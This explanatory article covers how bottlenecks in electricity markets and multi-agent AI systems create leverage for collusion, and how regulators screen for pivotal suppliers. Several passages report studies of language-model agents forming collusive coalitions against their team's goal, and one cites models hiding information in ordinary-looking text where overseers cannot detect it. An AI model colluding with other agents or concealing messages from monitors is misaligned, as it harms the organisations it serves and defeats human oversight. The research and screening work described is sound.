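# How bottlenecks give AI agents leverage to coordinate, and how to screen for them

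## Bottlenecks, leverage and coordination: the basic ideas

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share a job or trade with one another. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how those agents are starting to deal with other agents, first inside one organisation and then across several. The work is rarely spread evenly among them. For example, an insurer might use a dozen agents to handle claims. Several can read medical reports and several can estimate losses, but only three have permission to release payments. If those three slow down, claims pile up however well the other nine work.

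A bottleneck is a supplier, channel or role of limited capacity through which a system's work must pass. Whoever holds it has leverage, because the others must accept the holder's terms or go without. Economists have long studied such leverage among human firms. It is an open question whether leverage also leads AI agents to form coalitions, meaning subsets of agents that act together for an aim of their own. For the three payment agents, the question is whether they are more likely than the other nine to form a coalition, and whether they do more damage if they form one.

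### Three kinds of bottleneck

The simplest bottleneck is a sole supplier, such as the only power station with spare capacity on an evening when all the others are running at full output.

A constrained channel is a path with limited capacity, and the standard example is a transmission line. When a line is full, the power stations on the far side gain leverage because outside competitors can no longer reach their customers. This happens whether or not anyone owns or controls the line.

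A pivotal role is a position with sole authority over some decision. For example, *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hospital system in which one agent controls resources that the departments share.

Among AI agents, channels and roles probably matter more than sole suppliers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that developers can copy an agent at almost no cost. A shortage of agents therefore need not last long, but copying agents does not fix a shortage of permissions. The insurer could start fifty more copies of its payment agent in a minute and still have only three that are allowed to make payments.

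### How an electricity market clears

Much of the evidence comes from wholesale electricity markets, where regulators have had to define precisely when a supplier is indispensable. Electricity is expensive to store, supply has to match demand at every moment, and most households pay a fixed rate, so they do not cut back when the wholesale price jumps.

Power stations send the grid operator offers, each with a quantity and a price. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply covers demand, which the US federal energy regulator, FERC, calls economic dispatch. In the simplest version, the last offer accepted sets the price, and every accepted station receives that price, including those that asked for less. According to *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?*, by Potomac Economics, when a line is full the operator has to run more expensive stations in place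 of cheaper ones to avoid overloading it, and the price rises where the more expensive power is needed. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts (MW). Stations outside the town can produce at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line into town carries only 60 MW. The other 40 MW must come from stations inside the town, which produce at $50 per megawatt-hour. The price in town rises to $50 while the price outside stays at $20, without any misconduct. Engineers call such a town a load pocket.

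### Pivotal and jointly pivotal

A supplier is pivotal if the system cannot meet demand without it. According to Bushnell, Harvey and colleagues (2013), in *Report on the Appropriateness of the Three Pivotal Supplier Test*, this happens because the other suppliers, or the lines that carry their power, have too little capacity. A group is jointly pivotal if the system cannot meet demand without the group, even if the system could lose any one member and still meet demand.

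Suppose the town has three stations, A, B and C, each with 25 MW and a separate owner, and the market rules cap offers at $1,000. The town needs 40 MW from them. If A withdraws, B and C can still supply 50 MW, so A is not pivotal, and neither is B or C. If A and B both withdraw, C can supply only 25 MW, so A and B are jointly pivotal, as is any other pair.

If A alone asks for $1,000, the operator buys from B and C, the price stays at $50 and A sells nothing. If A and B both ask for $1,000, the operator buys all 25 MW from C and must buy the last 15 MW from A and B at the cap. If they split this evenly, each sells 7.5 MW and makes a profit of about $7,100 an hour instead of nothing. Joint pivotality therefore gives suppliers a reason to coordinate, because a high offer is profitable only if another supplier makes one too.

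It also gives the owners reasons not to cooperate. Station C, which took no part, sells all its power at $1,000 and makes more than three times as much as either of the others, so each owner would rather leave the high offers to the other two. A can also double its sales by asking for $999 while B stays at $1,000.

If C breaks down, A and B have 50 MW between them. B alone can supply only 25 MW, so the town must buy at least 15 MW from A at whatever price A names. A is now pivotal and needs no partner to raise the price. If instead C were running and the line carried 80 MW, the town would need only 20 MW from inside. Any one station could supply that, so all three would have to ask for high prices together to raise the price.

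Real markets can move between these conditions within hours. California ISO's *Report on day-ahead market competitiveness* (2020), from the market monitor at the state's main grid operator, covers two days of high prices that July. It uses the residual supply index, which is the capacity left after removing one or more suppliers, divided by demand. Between 4 and 5 p.m. on 30 July, the index was 1.13 without the largest supplier, 1.027 without the largest two and 0.971 without the largest three. Those three were therefore jointly pivotal, although the market could have met demand without any one or two of them. In the hour ending at 8 p.m., removing the largest supplier alone lowered the index to 0.969.

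The same arithmetic applies to the insurer. If 100 claims an hour need payment and each of the three payment agents can process 60, the insurer can keep up without one agent but not without two.

Market share is a poor guide to leverage. Blumsack and Lave examined three US electricity markets, in California, New York and the mid-Atlantic region, and found all three far less competitive than the usual concentration index, which is calculated from market shares, would suggest. Pivotality is also imperfect, because it classes a supplier as either pivotal or not, while leverage varies by degree. The calculation treats all spare capacity alike, however expensive. If B and C could run only at a cost of $400, A would not be pivotal, yet it could ask for $399 and still sell everything.

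A pivotal supplier does not always use its position. Bushnell, Harvey and Hobbs (2019), in *Opinion on System Market Power Mitigation*, reviewed the hours of 2018 in which California's market could not have met demand without its three largest suppliers. They reported that suppliers had exercised little or no market power in most of those hours. One likely reason is that a company that has already sold most of its output under fixed-price contracts gains little from a higher price today. Leverage is an ability, so an agent may have it without any motive to use it.

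### Unilateral power and collusion

Unilateral market power is one supplier's ability to raise the price profitably on its own. Collusion involves more than one supplier, and is explicit when they communicate or agree, for instance in a secret meeting. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) defines tacit collusion as a few suppliers coordinating to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense without an explicit agreement. They do this by watching one another. For example, supplier A keeps its offer at $1,000, although $999 would earn more today, because it expects supplier B to respond by cutting its own price tomorrow, and B reasons the same way.

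The town's price can therefore reach $1,000 by several routes:

- C is out of service, and A asks for the cap because it is pivotal.
- All three stations are running, and the owners of A and B have agreed on the telephone to ask for the cap.
- A and B have never spoken, but each keeps its offer high for fear of the other's retaliation.
- A and B each take a chance on a high offer, and on this occasion both do so at once.

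The last of these comes from Perekhodtsev, Lave and Blumsack's *The Model of Pivotal Oligopoly Applied to Electricity Markets* (2002). Their model has a single round, so no firm can reward or punish another, yet the firms sometimes push the price to the cap without explicit collusion. At one point they call this result "tacit collusion", although it lacks the threat of retaliation that the third case depends on.

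A high price alone does not establish collusion, because a customer in the town pays the same bill with or without it. Economists have faced this problem in practice. In the summer of 2000, California's five large generating companies often left capacity idle when prices exceeded the cost of running it, which fits either unilateral withholding or tacit collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou encountered the same ambiguity with learning algorithms on a small simulated grid. They picked three settings with prices above the competitive level and, in each, forced one bidder to deviate and pursue its own immediate profit. In two settings, rivals cut their offers, which hurt the deviator, and later gradually raised them again, as colluders would. In the third, rivals did not respond this way, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attributed the high price to the structure of the market.

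The same difficulty arises in teams of agents that share a goal, although they have no price to examine. Nakamura and colleagues count a coalition as collusive when its actions reduce the team's joint score by at least a set amount compared with normal operation. Honest agents that misunderstand the task can cause the same shortfall, so the researchers also measure whether coalition members fared better than everyone else and have a language model rate the agents' messages for signs of collusion. The messages can also be misleading, because some agents planned in text to collude but then often chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

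Which remedy could work depends on this distinction. Cutting off private messages may prevent an explicit agreement, but it does not reduce the leverage of an agent that is pivotal by itself. A second line into town, or a fourth agent with permission to pay, weakens both the agreement and the single agent's leverage. US antitrust law also separates the cases. It forbids firms from agreeing on prices but does not forbid a firm from using market power that it holds alone, and tacit collusion is hard to prosecute.

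### Two kinds of AI agent

The experiments with AI use two different sorts of agent. The older sort learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In the simulation by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, each power station's bidder chooses how steeply to price its output, the market clears, and the bidder sees how much it sold, what it earned and the price at each point on the grid. It then adjusts its pricing and repeats the process over 100,000 rounds. It never sees a rival's offer, starts with no knowledge of the grid or the market rules, and sends no messages when it bids. Any collusion between such bidders has to be tacit, and researchers can find it only in their behaviour.

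The newer kind of agent is built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Reid and colleagues describe it as working in a loop, in which the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and repeats. Such agents can also talk to each other. In the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, they take turns exchanging messages for a few rounds and then act. Language-model agents can therefore collude explicitly. One can propose a deal in its first message, whereas a trial-and-error bidder may need thousands of rounds to find a profitable pattern. Language-model agents usually leave a written record, but it does not always show everything they communicated. Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which language models hid information in ordinary-looking text, where an overseer could not detect it.

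Their goals also differ, which limits how far findings about one kind of agent apply to the other. A trial-and-error bidder's reward is its own station's profit, so exploiting a bottleneck serves the goal its designers gave it. The language-model agents in the COLOSSEUM experiments start with a goal shared by the whole team. They have reason to exploit a bottleneck only once some of them have acquired another goal, either from an instruction or in a way nobody intended.

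### Two claims to test

Bottlenecks plausibly make coordination more likely. In their review of work on human cartels, Idowu and colleagues note that collusion is easier when the actors are few, meet repeatedly, can see what the others do, and face little threat from newcomers. A bottleneck keeps the number of actors small and keeps newcomers out. But it can also leave one actor with no use for a partner, as when C breaks down and station A has all the leverage it needs. To test whether bottlenecks make coordination more likely, a researcher has to run the same agents with and without the bottleneck and measure coordination by something other than price, since the price may rise whether or not the agents coordinate.

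The other claim is that bottlenecks make coordination more harmful, so that a coalition that controls the scarce line or the payment permission does more damage than one of the same size that controls neither. An experimenter can test this by telling some agents to conspire and varying which roles they hold. This measures harm well, but it cannot show how often agents would conspire unprompted, because the experimenter told them to.

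Leverage and coordination need not increase together as a bottleneck tightens. In the town, three stations are needed to force a high price when the line carries 80 MW, two when it carries 60 MW, and only one when it carries 60 MW and C is down. At each step, customers become easier to exploit, but a station needs fewer partners to do it, and eventually none. Coordination might therefore be most common at moderate scarcity, and an experiment that compares only a severe bottleneck with none could miss it.

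## Theory: when a bottleneck makes coordination easier and when it makes it unnecessary

Suppliers that collude tacitly avoid undercutting each other because they expect their rivals to retaliate. Economists study this restraint with repeated games, in which the same suppliers set prices round after round and can see earlier rounds. The model gives an exact condition for collusion, which depends partly on spare capacity. A supplier with spare capacity gains more by undercutting its rivals, but rivals with spare capacity can also retaliate harder. A bottleneck removes spare capacity, so it weakens both the temptation to cheat and the punishment for cheating.

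### The patience condition

Suppose several suppliers have settled on a high price. In each round, a supplier can cooperate by keeping to that price and selling its share, or cheat by asking slightly less and selling as much as it can. Cheating raises its profit in that round, but the others respond by competing in every later round, which lowers its profit from then on.

The choice depends on how much the supplier values later rounds. Its discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next round. At a δ of 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now and a dollar the round after is worth 81 cents. A dollar in every round, starting today, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or $10. Cooperation pays if

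cooperate / (1 − δ) ≥ cheat + δ × punish / (1 − δ)

where each word stands for the profit per round in that situation. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (cheat − cooperate) / (cheat − punish)

The right-hand side is the minimum patience that collusion requires. It rises with the one-time gain from cheating and falls as punishment becomes harsher.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, work through the simplest case, in which identical firms have no capacity limits. A cheater takes the whole market for one round, and the price war that follows reduces everyone's profit to zero. With n firms, the minimum patience needed to sustain collusion is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. Each additional firm makes collusion harder, because a firm with a smaller share has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards.

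These thresholds are easier to meet than they look if δ reflects only the interest rate. Four firms can then collude at any rate up to 33 per cent per round, and a round in an electricity market may last an hour. Delay matters more, because if firms can observe or change prices only every third round, the minimum δ for four firms rises from 0.75 to 0.91. The prospect of newcomers also makes collusion harder, because a supplier has less to lose from a price war if competition will soon end the high profits anyway. If four suppliers have a δ of 0.9 but face a 20 per cent chance each round that entry wipes out their profits, their effective δ is 0.72, below the 0.75 they need. A bottleneck that keeps newcomers out removes this obstacle.

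An AI agent's patience depends on its training and instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) told language-model pricing agents to maximise profit over longer or shorter horizons. Prices were about 22 per cent above the competitive level when both agents were patient, about 10 per cent above it when only one was, and close to it when neither was. Prices therefore rose with patience, as the condition predicts, although the experiment had no bottleneck.

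The condition shows only whether collusion could last if it began. Competing in every round remains a stable outcome however patient the suppliers are, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory gives little guidance on which outcome an industry will reach. A lower minimum makes collusion possible for more suppliers, but not necessarily more frequent.

### Four suppliers with shrinking capacity

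*Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) adds capacity limits to this model. Suppose buyers need 100 units each round and will pay up to a cap of $1 a unit. Four suppliers have no costs and can each produce k units. The cheapest suppliers sell first, and each receives the price it asked for, unlike in the electricity auction described earlier. If all four collude at the cap, each sells 25 units and earns $25 a round.

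When k is 100, any one supplier can serve the whole market. A cheater earns almost $100 for one round and nothing afterwards, so the minimum patience is (100 − 25)/(100 − 0), or 0.75, the same as without capacity limits.

When k is 40, a cheater can sell only 40 units. The other three can together produce 120, still enough to serve everyone and leave the cheater with nothing. The minimum falls to (40 − 25)/(40 − 0), or 0.375.

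When k is 30, each supplier is pivotal because the other three can produce only 90 units. It can ask for $1, sell the last 10 units and earn $10 whatever the others do. The minimum is (30 − 25)/(30 − 10), or 0.25.

| Capacity of each supplier | Residual supply index without one supplier | Profit from cheating | Profit under punishment | Minimum patience | What collusion adds per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
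| 100 | 3.0 | $100 | $0 | 0.75 | $25 |
| 40 | 1.2 | $40 | $0 | 0.375 | $25 |
| 30 | 0.9 | $30 | $10 | 0.25 | $15 |
| 26 | 0.78 | $26 | $22 | 0.25 | $3 |
| 25 | 0.75 | $25 | $25 | none needed | $0 |

Tighter capacity makes collusion easier until the residual supply index reaches 1. Below that point, the minimum stays at 0.25 because the smaller gain from cheating and the weaker punishment cancel exactly, but the benefit of colluding shrinks. At 30 units each, competing suppliers have no stable price. When prices are low, any supplier would rather charge $1 and sell the leftover 10 units, and when prices are high, any supplier would rather undercut. In the model, they vary their prices unpredictably between 33 cents and $1, and each earns $10 on average. Buyers pay about $40 in total, compared with $100 under collusion. At 25 units each, all four suppliers sell everything at the price cap without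 coordinating.

A cartel is therefore most attractive when the index is just above 1. With 34 units each, no supplier is pivotal but any two are jointly pivotal, and collusion requires a patience of only about 0.26 while still adding the full $25. This supports the idea that coordination might be most common at moderate scarcity, at least where buyers need a fixed amount and the suppliers are equal.

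The $10 that a pivotal supplier can guarantee itself is its security level. It equals demand minus the capacity of everyone else, multiplied by the cap, so the subtraction that identifies a pivotal supplier also shows how far its partners can punish it. Lambson's *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (1987) proves that credible punishments can push firms down to this level, and they can never push a firm below it. (The residual supply index also appears in the limits on markups and wasted cost that Lin and Bitar (2017), in *A Structural Characterization of Market Power in Electric Power Networks*, derived for power markets.)

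A punishment is credible only if the punishers prefer to carry it out. Compte and colleagues construct one in which every firm sets a price of zero for several rounds, then returns to the high price. If any firm refuses to take part, the punishment starts over. The learning bidders described earlier followed a roughly similar pattern.

### When buyers can cut back

In this example, the minimum stops falling at 0.25 but does not rise again, because buyers take 100 units at any price up to the cap. *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (Brock and Scheinkman, 1981) models buyers who purchase less as the price rises. A cartel then has to hold back output, and severe scarcity makes collusion harder.

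Suppose buyers would take 100 units at a price of zero and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Four suppliers with no costs earn the most as a group by charging $50 and selling 50 units, or $625 each. If each has a capacity of 40 units, the formulas give a minimum patience of 0.69. It falls to 0.57 at 25 units each, then rises to 0.63 at 20, 0.83 at 15 and 0.96 at 13.

With a capacity of 13 units each, the four suppliers can produce 52 in total, barely more than the cartel wants to sell. A cheater sells its full 13 units at just under $50 and gains about $25 for one round. The most the others can do to punish it is produce at full capacity too, which lowers the price to $48 and leaves the cheater with $624 a round instead of $625. Only a very patient supplier would give up $25 today to avoid losing $1 in every later round. But the cartel's failure hardly helps the buyers, who pay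 $48 instead of $50.

Adding a supplier can therefore make matters worse. Suppose each supplier has 15 units and a δ of 0.7. Four suppliers would charge $40 if they competed, and the highest price they could enforce by threatening one another is $42. A fifth supplier lowers the competitive price to $25, which makes a price war much more costly for them, so the five can enforce the full $50. The group keeps this ability until a twelfth supplier joins. The published version, *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (1985), shows more generally that an extra firm reduces each member's share of the cartel's profit but increases what each would lose if the cartel collapsed. A fifth supplier still helps buyers if the group never learns to collude, so the risk of collusion is a poor reason to avoid adding capacity, though it is a reason to watch prices afterward.

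Which version applies depends on how much buyers can cut back. The insurer has to pay valid claims, so its demand for payments is close to fixed. A research team whose search agent becomes too expensive can run fewer searches.

### Unequal suppliers

The calculations so far give every supplier the same capacity. Suppose instead that one supplier has 60 units and the other three have 20 each, so the total is still 120, and buyers still need 100. Compte and colleagues show that collusion is easiest to maintain if each supplier's share of sales matches its share of capacity, so the large supplier sells 50 units. It can sell 60 by cheating. After it cheats, the three small suppliers can supply only 60 of the 100 units buyers need, so it still sells 40 at the cap. The minimum patience is (60 − 50)/(60 − 40), or 0.5, twice the figure for four equal suppliers.

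When the small suppliers together cannot meet demand, the largest supplier is the hardest to keep in a cartel, because it gains most by cheating and the others have little capacity to punish it. In that case, moving capacity from a small supplier to the largest makes collusion even harder. If the small suppliers can meet all demand without the largest, the same transfer has no effect or makes collusion somewhat easier.

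The researchers applied their model to Nestlé's proposed purchase in 1992 of Perrier, the largest seller of bottled water in France. Nestlé planned to pass Perrier's Volvic spring to a competitor, BSN. From estimated capacities, the researchers calculated a minimum patience of 0.59 before the merger. With the transfer of Volvic it would have been 0.50, because Nestlé and BSN would each have been able to supply the whole market. Without the transfer it would have been 0.75, because BSN could have covered only about a third of demand. The European Commission thought that Nestlé and BSN would have a strong common interest in high prices even without the transfer. It approved the purchase with the transfer, on condition that Nestlé also sold brands and capacity to a new third firm, which gives a minimum of 0.61. A lower minimum means that collusion would be easier to sustain, but these figures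 do not show that anyone colluded.

Unequal capacity can break a cartel and still leave buyers worse off. In the example with suppliers of 60, 20, 20 and 20 units, the large supplier can secure $40 by itself, and its high prices also protect the small ones. Even if all four compete, buyers pay at least $80 a round on average, compared with $40 when four equal suppliers compete. Collusion would add at most another $20. A regulator who looked only at the minimum patience needed for collusion would prefer the unequal market, even though buyers there already bear most of the harm a cartel could do.

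### How the pricing rule changes the result

The four suppliers again have 30 units each and buyers need 100, but now the last accepted offer sets one price for everyone, as in the electricity auction. If three suppliers offer their power for nothing and the fourth asks for the $1 cap, buyers still need 10 units from the fourth, so all four receive $1 per unit. The fourth earns only $10, but it can't do better, because a lower offer would reduce the price it receives. The other three earn $30 each. Buyers pay the full $100 after a single round, and the suppliers need no threats or patience to achieve this.

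This is the clearest case of a bottleneck making coordination unnecessary. Fabra (2003) notes in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* that with fixed demand, suppliers in a uniform-price auction can often reach the monopoly outcome in one round. The four still have to sort out who makes the high offer, because each would rather earn $30 than $10. If two make high offers, they share the cost of keeping the price up, and if none does, the price collapses. In a repeated auction, they can take turns and earn an average of $25 each.

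Fabra's own model has two suppliers and buyers who cut back as the price rises. When neither supplier can serve the whole market alone, their best scheme under the uniform-price rule is for one to bid high and the other very low, and to swap roles each round. The low bidder sells all its capacity at the high price, so it has no reason to cheat. The high bidder cannot profitably undercut a bid that is already close to zero. If each supplier is instead paid its own bid, a very low bid earns very little, so both must bid the same high price, and each is tempted to bid slightly less. The uniform-price rule therefore supports collusion at least as well as the other rule, and better for some capacities. It may also hide collusion better, because identical high bids look suspicious, whereas unequal bids and shifting market shares also occur when suppliers compete.

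Dechenaux and Kovenock (2007), in *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions*, point out that Fabra's scheme has no advantage when each of two suppliers could produce the whole monopoly output. They then let suppliers choose how much to offer as well as the price. If each offers only its share of the monopoly output, and at a low price, the shortage pushes the market price up to the monopoly level. No supplier can win customers by undercutting, and one that offers more lowers the price for itself as well. The group in effect creates its own bottleneck, which makes collusion possible for less patient suppliers even where the market has ample capacity. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a dozen payment agents that each accept fewer claims than they could process.

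### What a coalition adds to its members' separate power

The repeated-game models are about whether suppliers can hold an agreement together. Sun and Wu (2020), in *Market Power in Convex Hull Pricing*, ask how much suppliers could gain if they did. They study a way of pricing electricity that accounts for the cost of starting a power station. The operator makes extra payments to stations for which the market price alone is not enough, and it sets the price to minimize these payments.

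Their index of market power for a generator measures the most it could add to its profit by misstating its costs. To calculate it, they take how much more the whole system would cost to run without the generator and subtract the profit the generator would earn by bidding honestly. For a pair of generators, they remove both from the system and subtract the profits both would earn by bidding honestly. They prove that the index for a pair is always at least as large as the sum of the two separate indices, a property they call supermodularity.

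A small example without start-up costs shows why. Four generators of 100 MW each have costs of $10, $20, $30 and $60 per megawatt-hour, and customers need 200 MW. If all four bid their true costs, the two cheapest run, the price is $20 and the system costs $3,000 an hour. The $10 generator makes an hourly profit of $1,000 and the $20 generator makes none. Without the $10 generator, the system would cost $5,000, so that generator's index is 5,000 − 3,000 − 1,000, or $1,000. It can earn this extra profit by bidding just under $30. The index for the $20 generator is also $1,000. Without both, the operator would have to run the $30 and $60 generators at a cost of $9,000, so the index for the pair is 9,000 − 3,000 − 1,000, or $5,000. The pair's index is higher than the sum of the two individual indices because the second replacement generator costs more than the first.

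In this example, the pair's index is an upper bound that the two generators cannot quite reach. Their best plan is for the $20 generator to stand idle while the $10 generator sells at just under $60, which adds $4,000 to their joint profit. That is still twice what they could gain separately, but they would need some way to share the money.

Sun and Wu also tested a standard model grid, altered so that each of its 24 generators had 100 MW. They varied demand from 510 to 1,734 MW and examined coalitions of up to six generators. Larger coalitions were more likely to have some market power, and their average power grew almost in proportion to their size. But the generators outside a coalition could always produce at least 1,800 MW, more than the highest demand, so no coalition was jointly pivotal. The test shows what happens when coalitions force the operator to use more expensive replacements.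 It doesn't cover what happens when replacements run out and only a price cap limits what a coalition can charge, or when full transmission lines create load pockets.

The theorem is compatible with the finding that tight capacity leaves less for a cartel to add. With 40 units each, the four suppliers in the earlier example can earn $100 together but can guarantee themselves nothing by acting separately. With 30 units each, they can guarantee themselves a combined $40 separately, and with 25 units each, the full $100. The sum of the separate powers never exceeds joint power, but it gets closer to it as capacity tightens.

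### Intermediaries on every path

Channels and roles need a different model, because they often pass work along a chain. *Networks* (2016), a survey of economic research, notes that people who are critical to a transaction can use their position to get better terms, and that their bargaining can cause substantial friction and waste. Choi, Galeotti and Goyal model this in *Trading in Networks*, where a good can reach its buyer only through intermediaries, and each intermediary names a fee. According to *Trading in Complex Networks* (2019), trade takes place in this model if the fees along some path add up to no more than the good is worth.

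Suppose the good is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. If two intermediaries offer separate direct routes, each undercuts the other until the fee approaches zero. If all routes pass through one intermediary, it can ask for the whole $100. That intermediary is a critical trader, the network version of a pivotal one. If the route also requires one of two interchangeable intermediaries, those two compete their fees down to nothing, but the critical trader takes what they give up, so their competition does not help the buyer.

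Two critical traders in a row need to coordinate to keep their combined fee down, whereas the power stations in the town coordinate to keep the price up. Any pair of fees that adds up to $100 is stable, but if each trader asks for $60, the trade fails and both earn nothing. Messages between the traders may save the trade without harming the buyer.

Fees can be high even when no trader is critical. Suppose the buyer can choose between two routes, each with two intermediaries. Those on the first route charge $50 each, and those on the second each ask for $100. The second pair can win the trade only if both cut their fees, because the route still costs $100 if just one of them works for free. The first pair can therefore keep the whole $100, although the buyer could do without any one of the four. Low fees on both routes are also stable, and the model alone does not determine which outcome will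 occur.

If every claim the insurer handles must pass a single fraud checker and then a single payment agent, either agent can stop the process alone, and their combined demands may block claims that both would benefit from processing. If the insurer adds a second route with its own checker and payment agent, no single agent can stop all payments. However, the checker on one route and the payment agent on the other could still do so by acting together, so the two are jointly pivotal even though they do different jobs.

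## How electricity regulators find indispensable suppliers

Regulators often cannot tell whether two power companies are coordinating. But they can find out how much capacity each company owns, how much power the lines can carry and how much customers need. From those figures they can work out which companies could raise the price, even if none has tried. This is called a structural screen. A conduct test instead looks at what suppliers do, such as whether they ask for far more than their costs. Some US grid operators run structural screens automatically when they clear the market, and use the results to decide whose offers to cap.

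### Why market shares mislead

Competition authorities traditionally measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal firms score 5,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000.

Suppose ten suppliers have 10 MW each. If customers need 85 MW, any nine can provide it, so no supplier is pivotal. If customers need 95 MW, nine can provide only 90 MW, so all ten are pivotal. The HHI is 1,000 in both cases because its formula doesn't include demand.

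This omission matters less in most markets, because customers can wait or go to a rival when a seller doubles its price. Electricity customers on a hot evening can rarely do either, so even a seller with a small share can be indispensable if the others can't meet demand without it. Lin and Bitar cite Sheffrin's analysis of California's 2000–2001 electricity crisis, which found that no supplier had more than 20 per cent of the market and that suppliers with less than 10 per cent could often move the price.

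Concentration measures and pivotal-supplier tests still give very different results. PJM runs the grid for more than 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. The *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), by its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, puts the average HHI in 2025 at 714, which is unconcentrated by FERC's standards. Yet a pivotal-supplier test found the structure of the day-ahead market uncompetitive on 95.3 per cent of days.

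The theory behind the HHI assumes that customers respond to prices. *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets* (Newbery, 2008) starts from the standard model in which each firm chooses how much to produce. In this model, a firm's markup equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The markup, known as the Lerner index, is the price minus the firm's marginal cost, divided by the price. For a firm with 30 per cent of the market and an ε of 0.2, the formula gives a markup of 150 per cent of the price, which is impossible unless marginal cost is negative.

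### Removing suppliers one, two and three at a time

To run a pivotal supplier test, an operator removes one supplier's capacity and checks whether the rest can meet demand. The residual supply index expresses the result as a ratio:

residual supply index = (total supply − supply of those removed) / demand

Total supply includes imports, up to the capacity of the transmission lines. If the index is below 1, the supplier is pivotal, or the group is jointly pivotal. California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) calls the index RSI1, RSI2 or RSI3 when it excludes the largest one, two or three suppliers. A market fails the three pivotal supplier test if RSI3 is below 1. In this simple form of the test, the operator needs to check only the three largest suppliers, because a market that can meet demand without them can meet it without any other three.

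A hypothetical town needs 100 MW. Its import line carries 40 MW, and three local plants with separate owners can produce 50 MW (A), 30 MW (B) and 20 MW (C), so total supply is 140 MW. If the operator upgraded the line to 60 MW, total supply would rise to 160 MW.

| Suppliers removed | MW left with a 40 MW line | Index | MW left with a 60 MW line | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.9 | 110 | 1.1 |
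| B | 110 | 1.1 | 130 | 1.3 |
| C | 120 | 1.2 | 140 | 1.4 |
| B and C | 90 | 0.9 | 110 | 1.1 |
| A and C | 70 | 0.7 | 90 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 60 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 0.4 | 60 | 0.6 |

With the smaller line, A is pivotal. B and C are not pivotal individually, but together they own 50 MW and score 0.9, the same as A, so the town depends on the pair as much as it depends on A. If one company bought both plants, it would be pivotal, even though no plant or line had changed. The screen's accuracy therefore depends on how well the operator knows who controls what.

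With the larger line, the town has enough power without A, or without both B and C. It would still run short without A and either B or C, so each of those pairs is jointly pivotal. A test that removes one supplier at a time would now pass all three plants, even though A needs to coordinate with only one other plant to threaten the town's supply.

The town also fails the three-supplier test with either line. It has three local owners, so removing three leaves just imports, and the town would pass only if the line could carry the full 100 MW. Any place with three or fewer local owners fails as soon as it needs some local power. This makes the test strict in small markets, where a town that needs 1 MW from its local plants fails just as one that needs 60 MW does. The index would differ, at 0.99 in the first town and 0.4 in the second.

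### What counts as supply

The formula doesn't specify how much of a supplier's capacity an operator should remove. Newbery excludes from this amount any power already sold on terms unrelated to today's price, because the supplier gains nothing from a higher price on those sales. If A had sold 15 of its 50 MW on such terms, the operator would remove only 35 MW, and A's index with the smaller line would be 1.05 instead of 0.9.

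Physical limits also affect how much a supplier can withhold. For the day-ahead market, California ISO assumes that the largest suppliers could withhold everything they have. For the real-time market, it counts their stations at the lowest output they could reach in the interval, given how fast they can ramp down and what reserves they owe, and counts all other stations at the highest output they could reach. If A could get no lower than 20 MW in the next 15 minutes, it could withhold only 30 MW, and its index would be 1.1.

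RSI3 reached its lowest real-time value of 2025, 0.95, on the evening of 21 August, across most of the western grid areas that trade with California in real time. The three largest suppliers' minimum output plus everyone else's maximum came to 118,903 MW, against demand of 125,165 MW. RSI3 was below 1 during 535 quarter-hours that year (1.5 per cent of the total), up from 363 in 2024.

In California's own day-ahead market the trend went the other way:

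| Hours with an index below 1 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the largest supplier | 44 | 26 | 24 | 0 |
| Without the largest two | 79 | 75 | 97 | 7 |
| Without the largest three | 130 | 129 | 176 | 23 |

The market monitor attributes the improvement in 2025 to new batteries and lower demand. Cheap storage makes electricity suppliers less indispensable, at least when the largest suppliers don't own the batteries.

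### The federal screens

FERC applies two screens to companies that want to sell power at market prices instead of regulated rates. Both use uncommitted capacity, roughly what a seller has left after meeting its existing obligations.

- The market share screen compares the seller's uncommitted capacity with that of the whole market, in each of the four seasons.
- The pivotal supplier screen checks whether the market could meet its annual peak demand without the seller and its affiliates.

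FERC presumes that a seller has market power if it fails either screen and has none if it passes both, though anyone can try to rebut either presumption. The pivotal supplier screen covers only the peak and only what a seller could do alone, so FERC relies on the share screen to cover the rest of the year and the risk of coordination with other sellers. In the town with the smaller line, A would fail the pivotal supplier screen, but B and C would pass it if they had separate owners, so only the share screen could raise a concern about B and C together.

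A seller that fails can submit a more detailed study, the Delivered Price Test. It covers ten combinations of season and demand, including an extreme summer peak. For each, the seller sets a market price and identifies every supplier that could deliver power, including transmission costs, for no more than 5 per cent above that price. The seller then subtracts the power each supplier needs for its own customers and repeats the pivotal supplier and concentration calculations with the remainder. Unlike the simple index, this study leaves out stations that are too expensive to compete.

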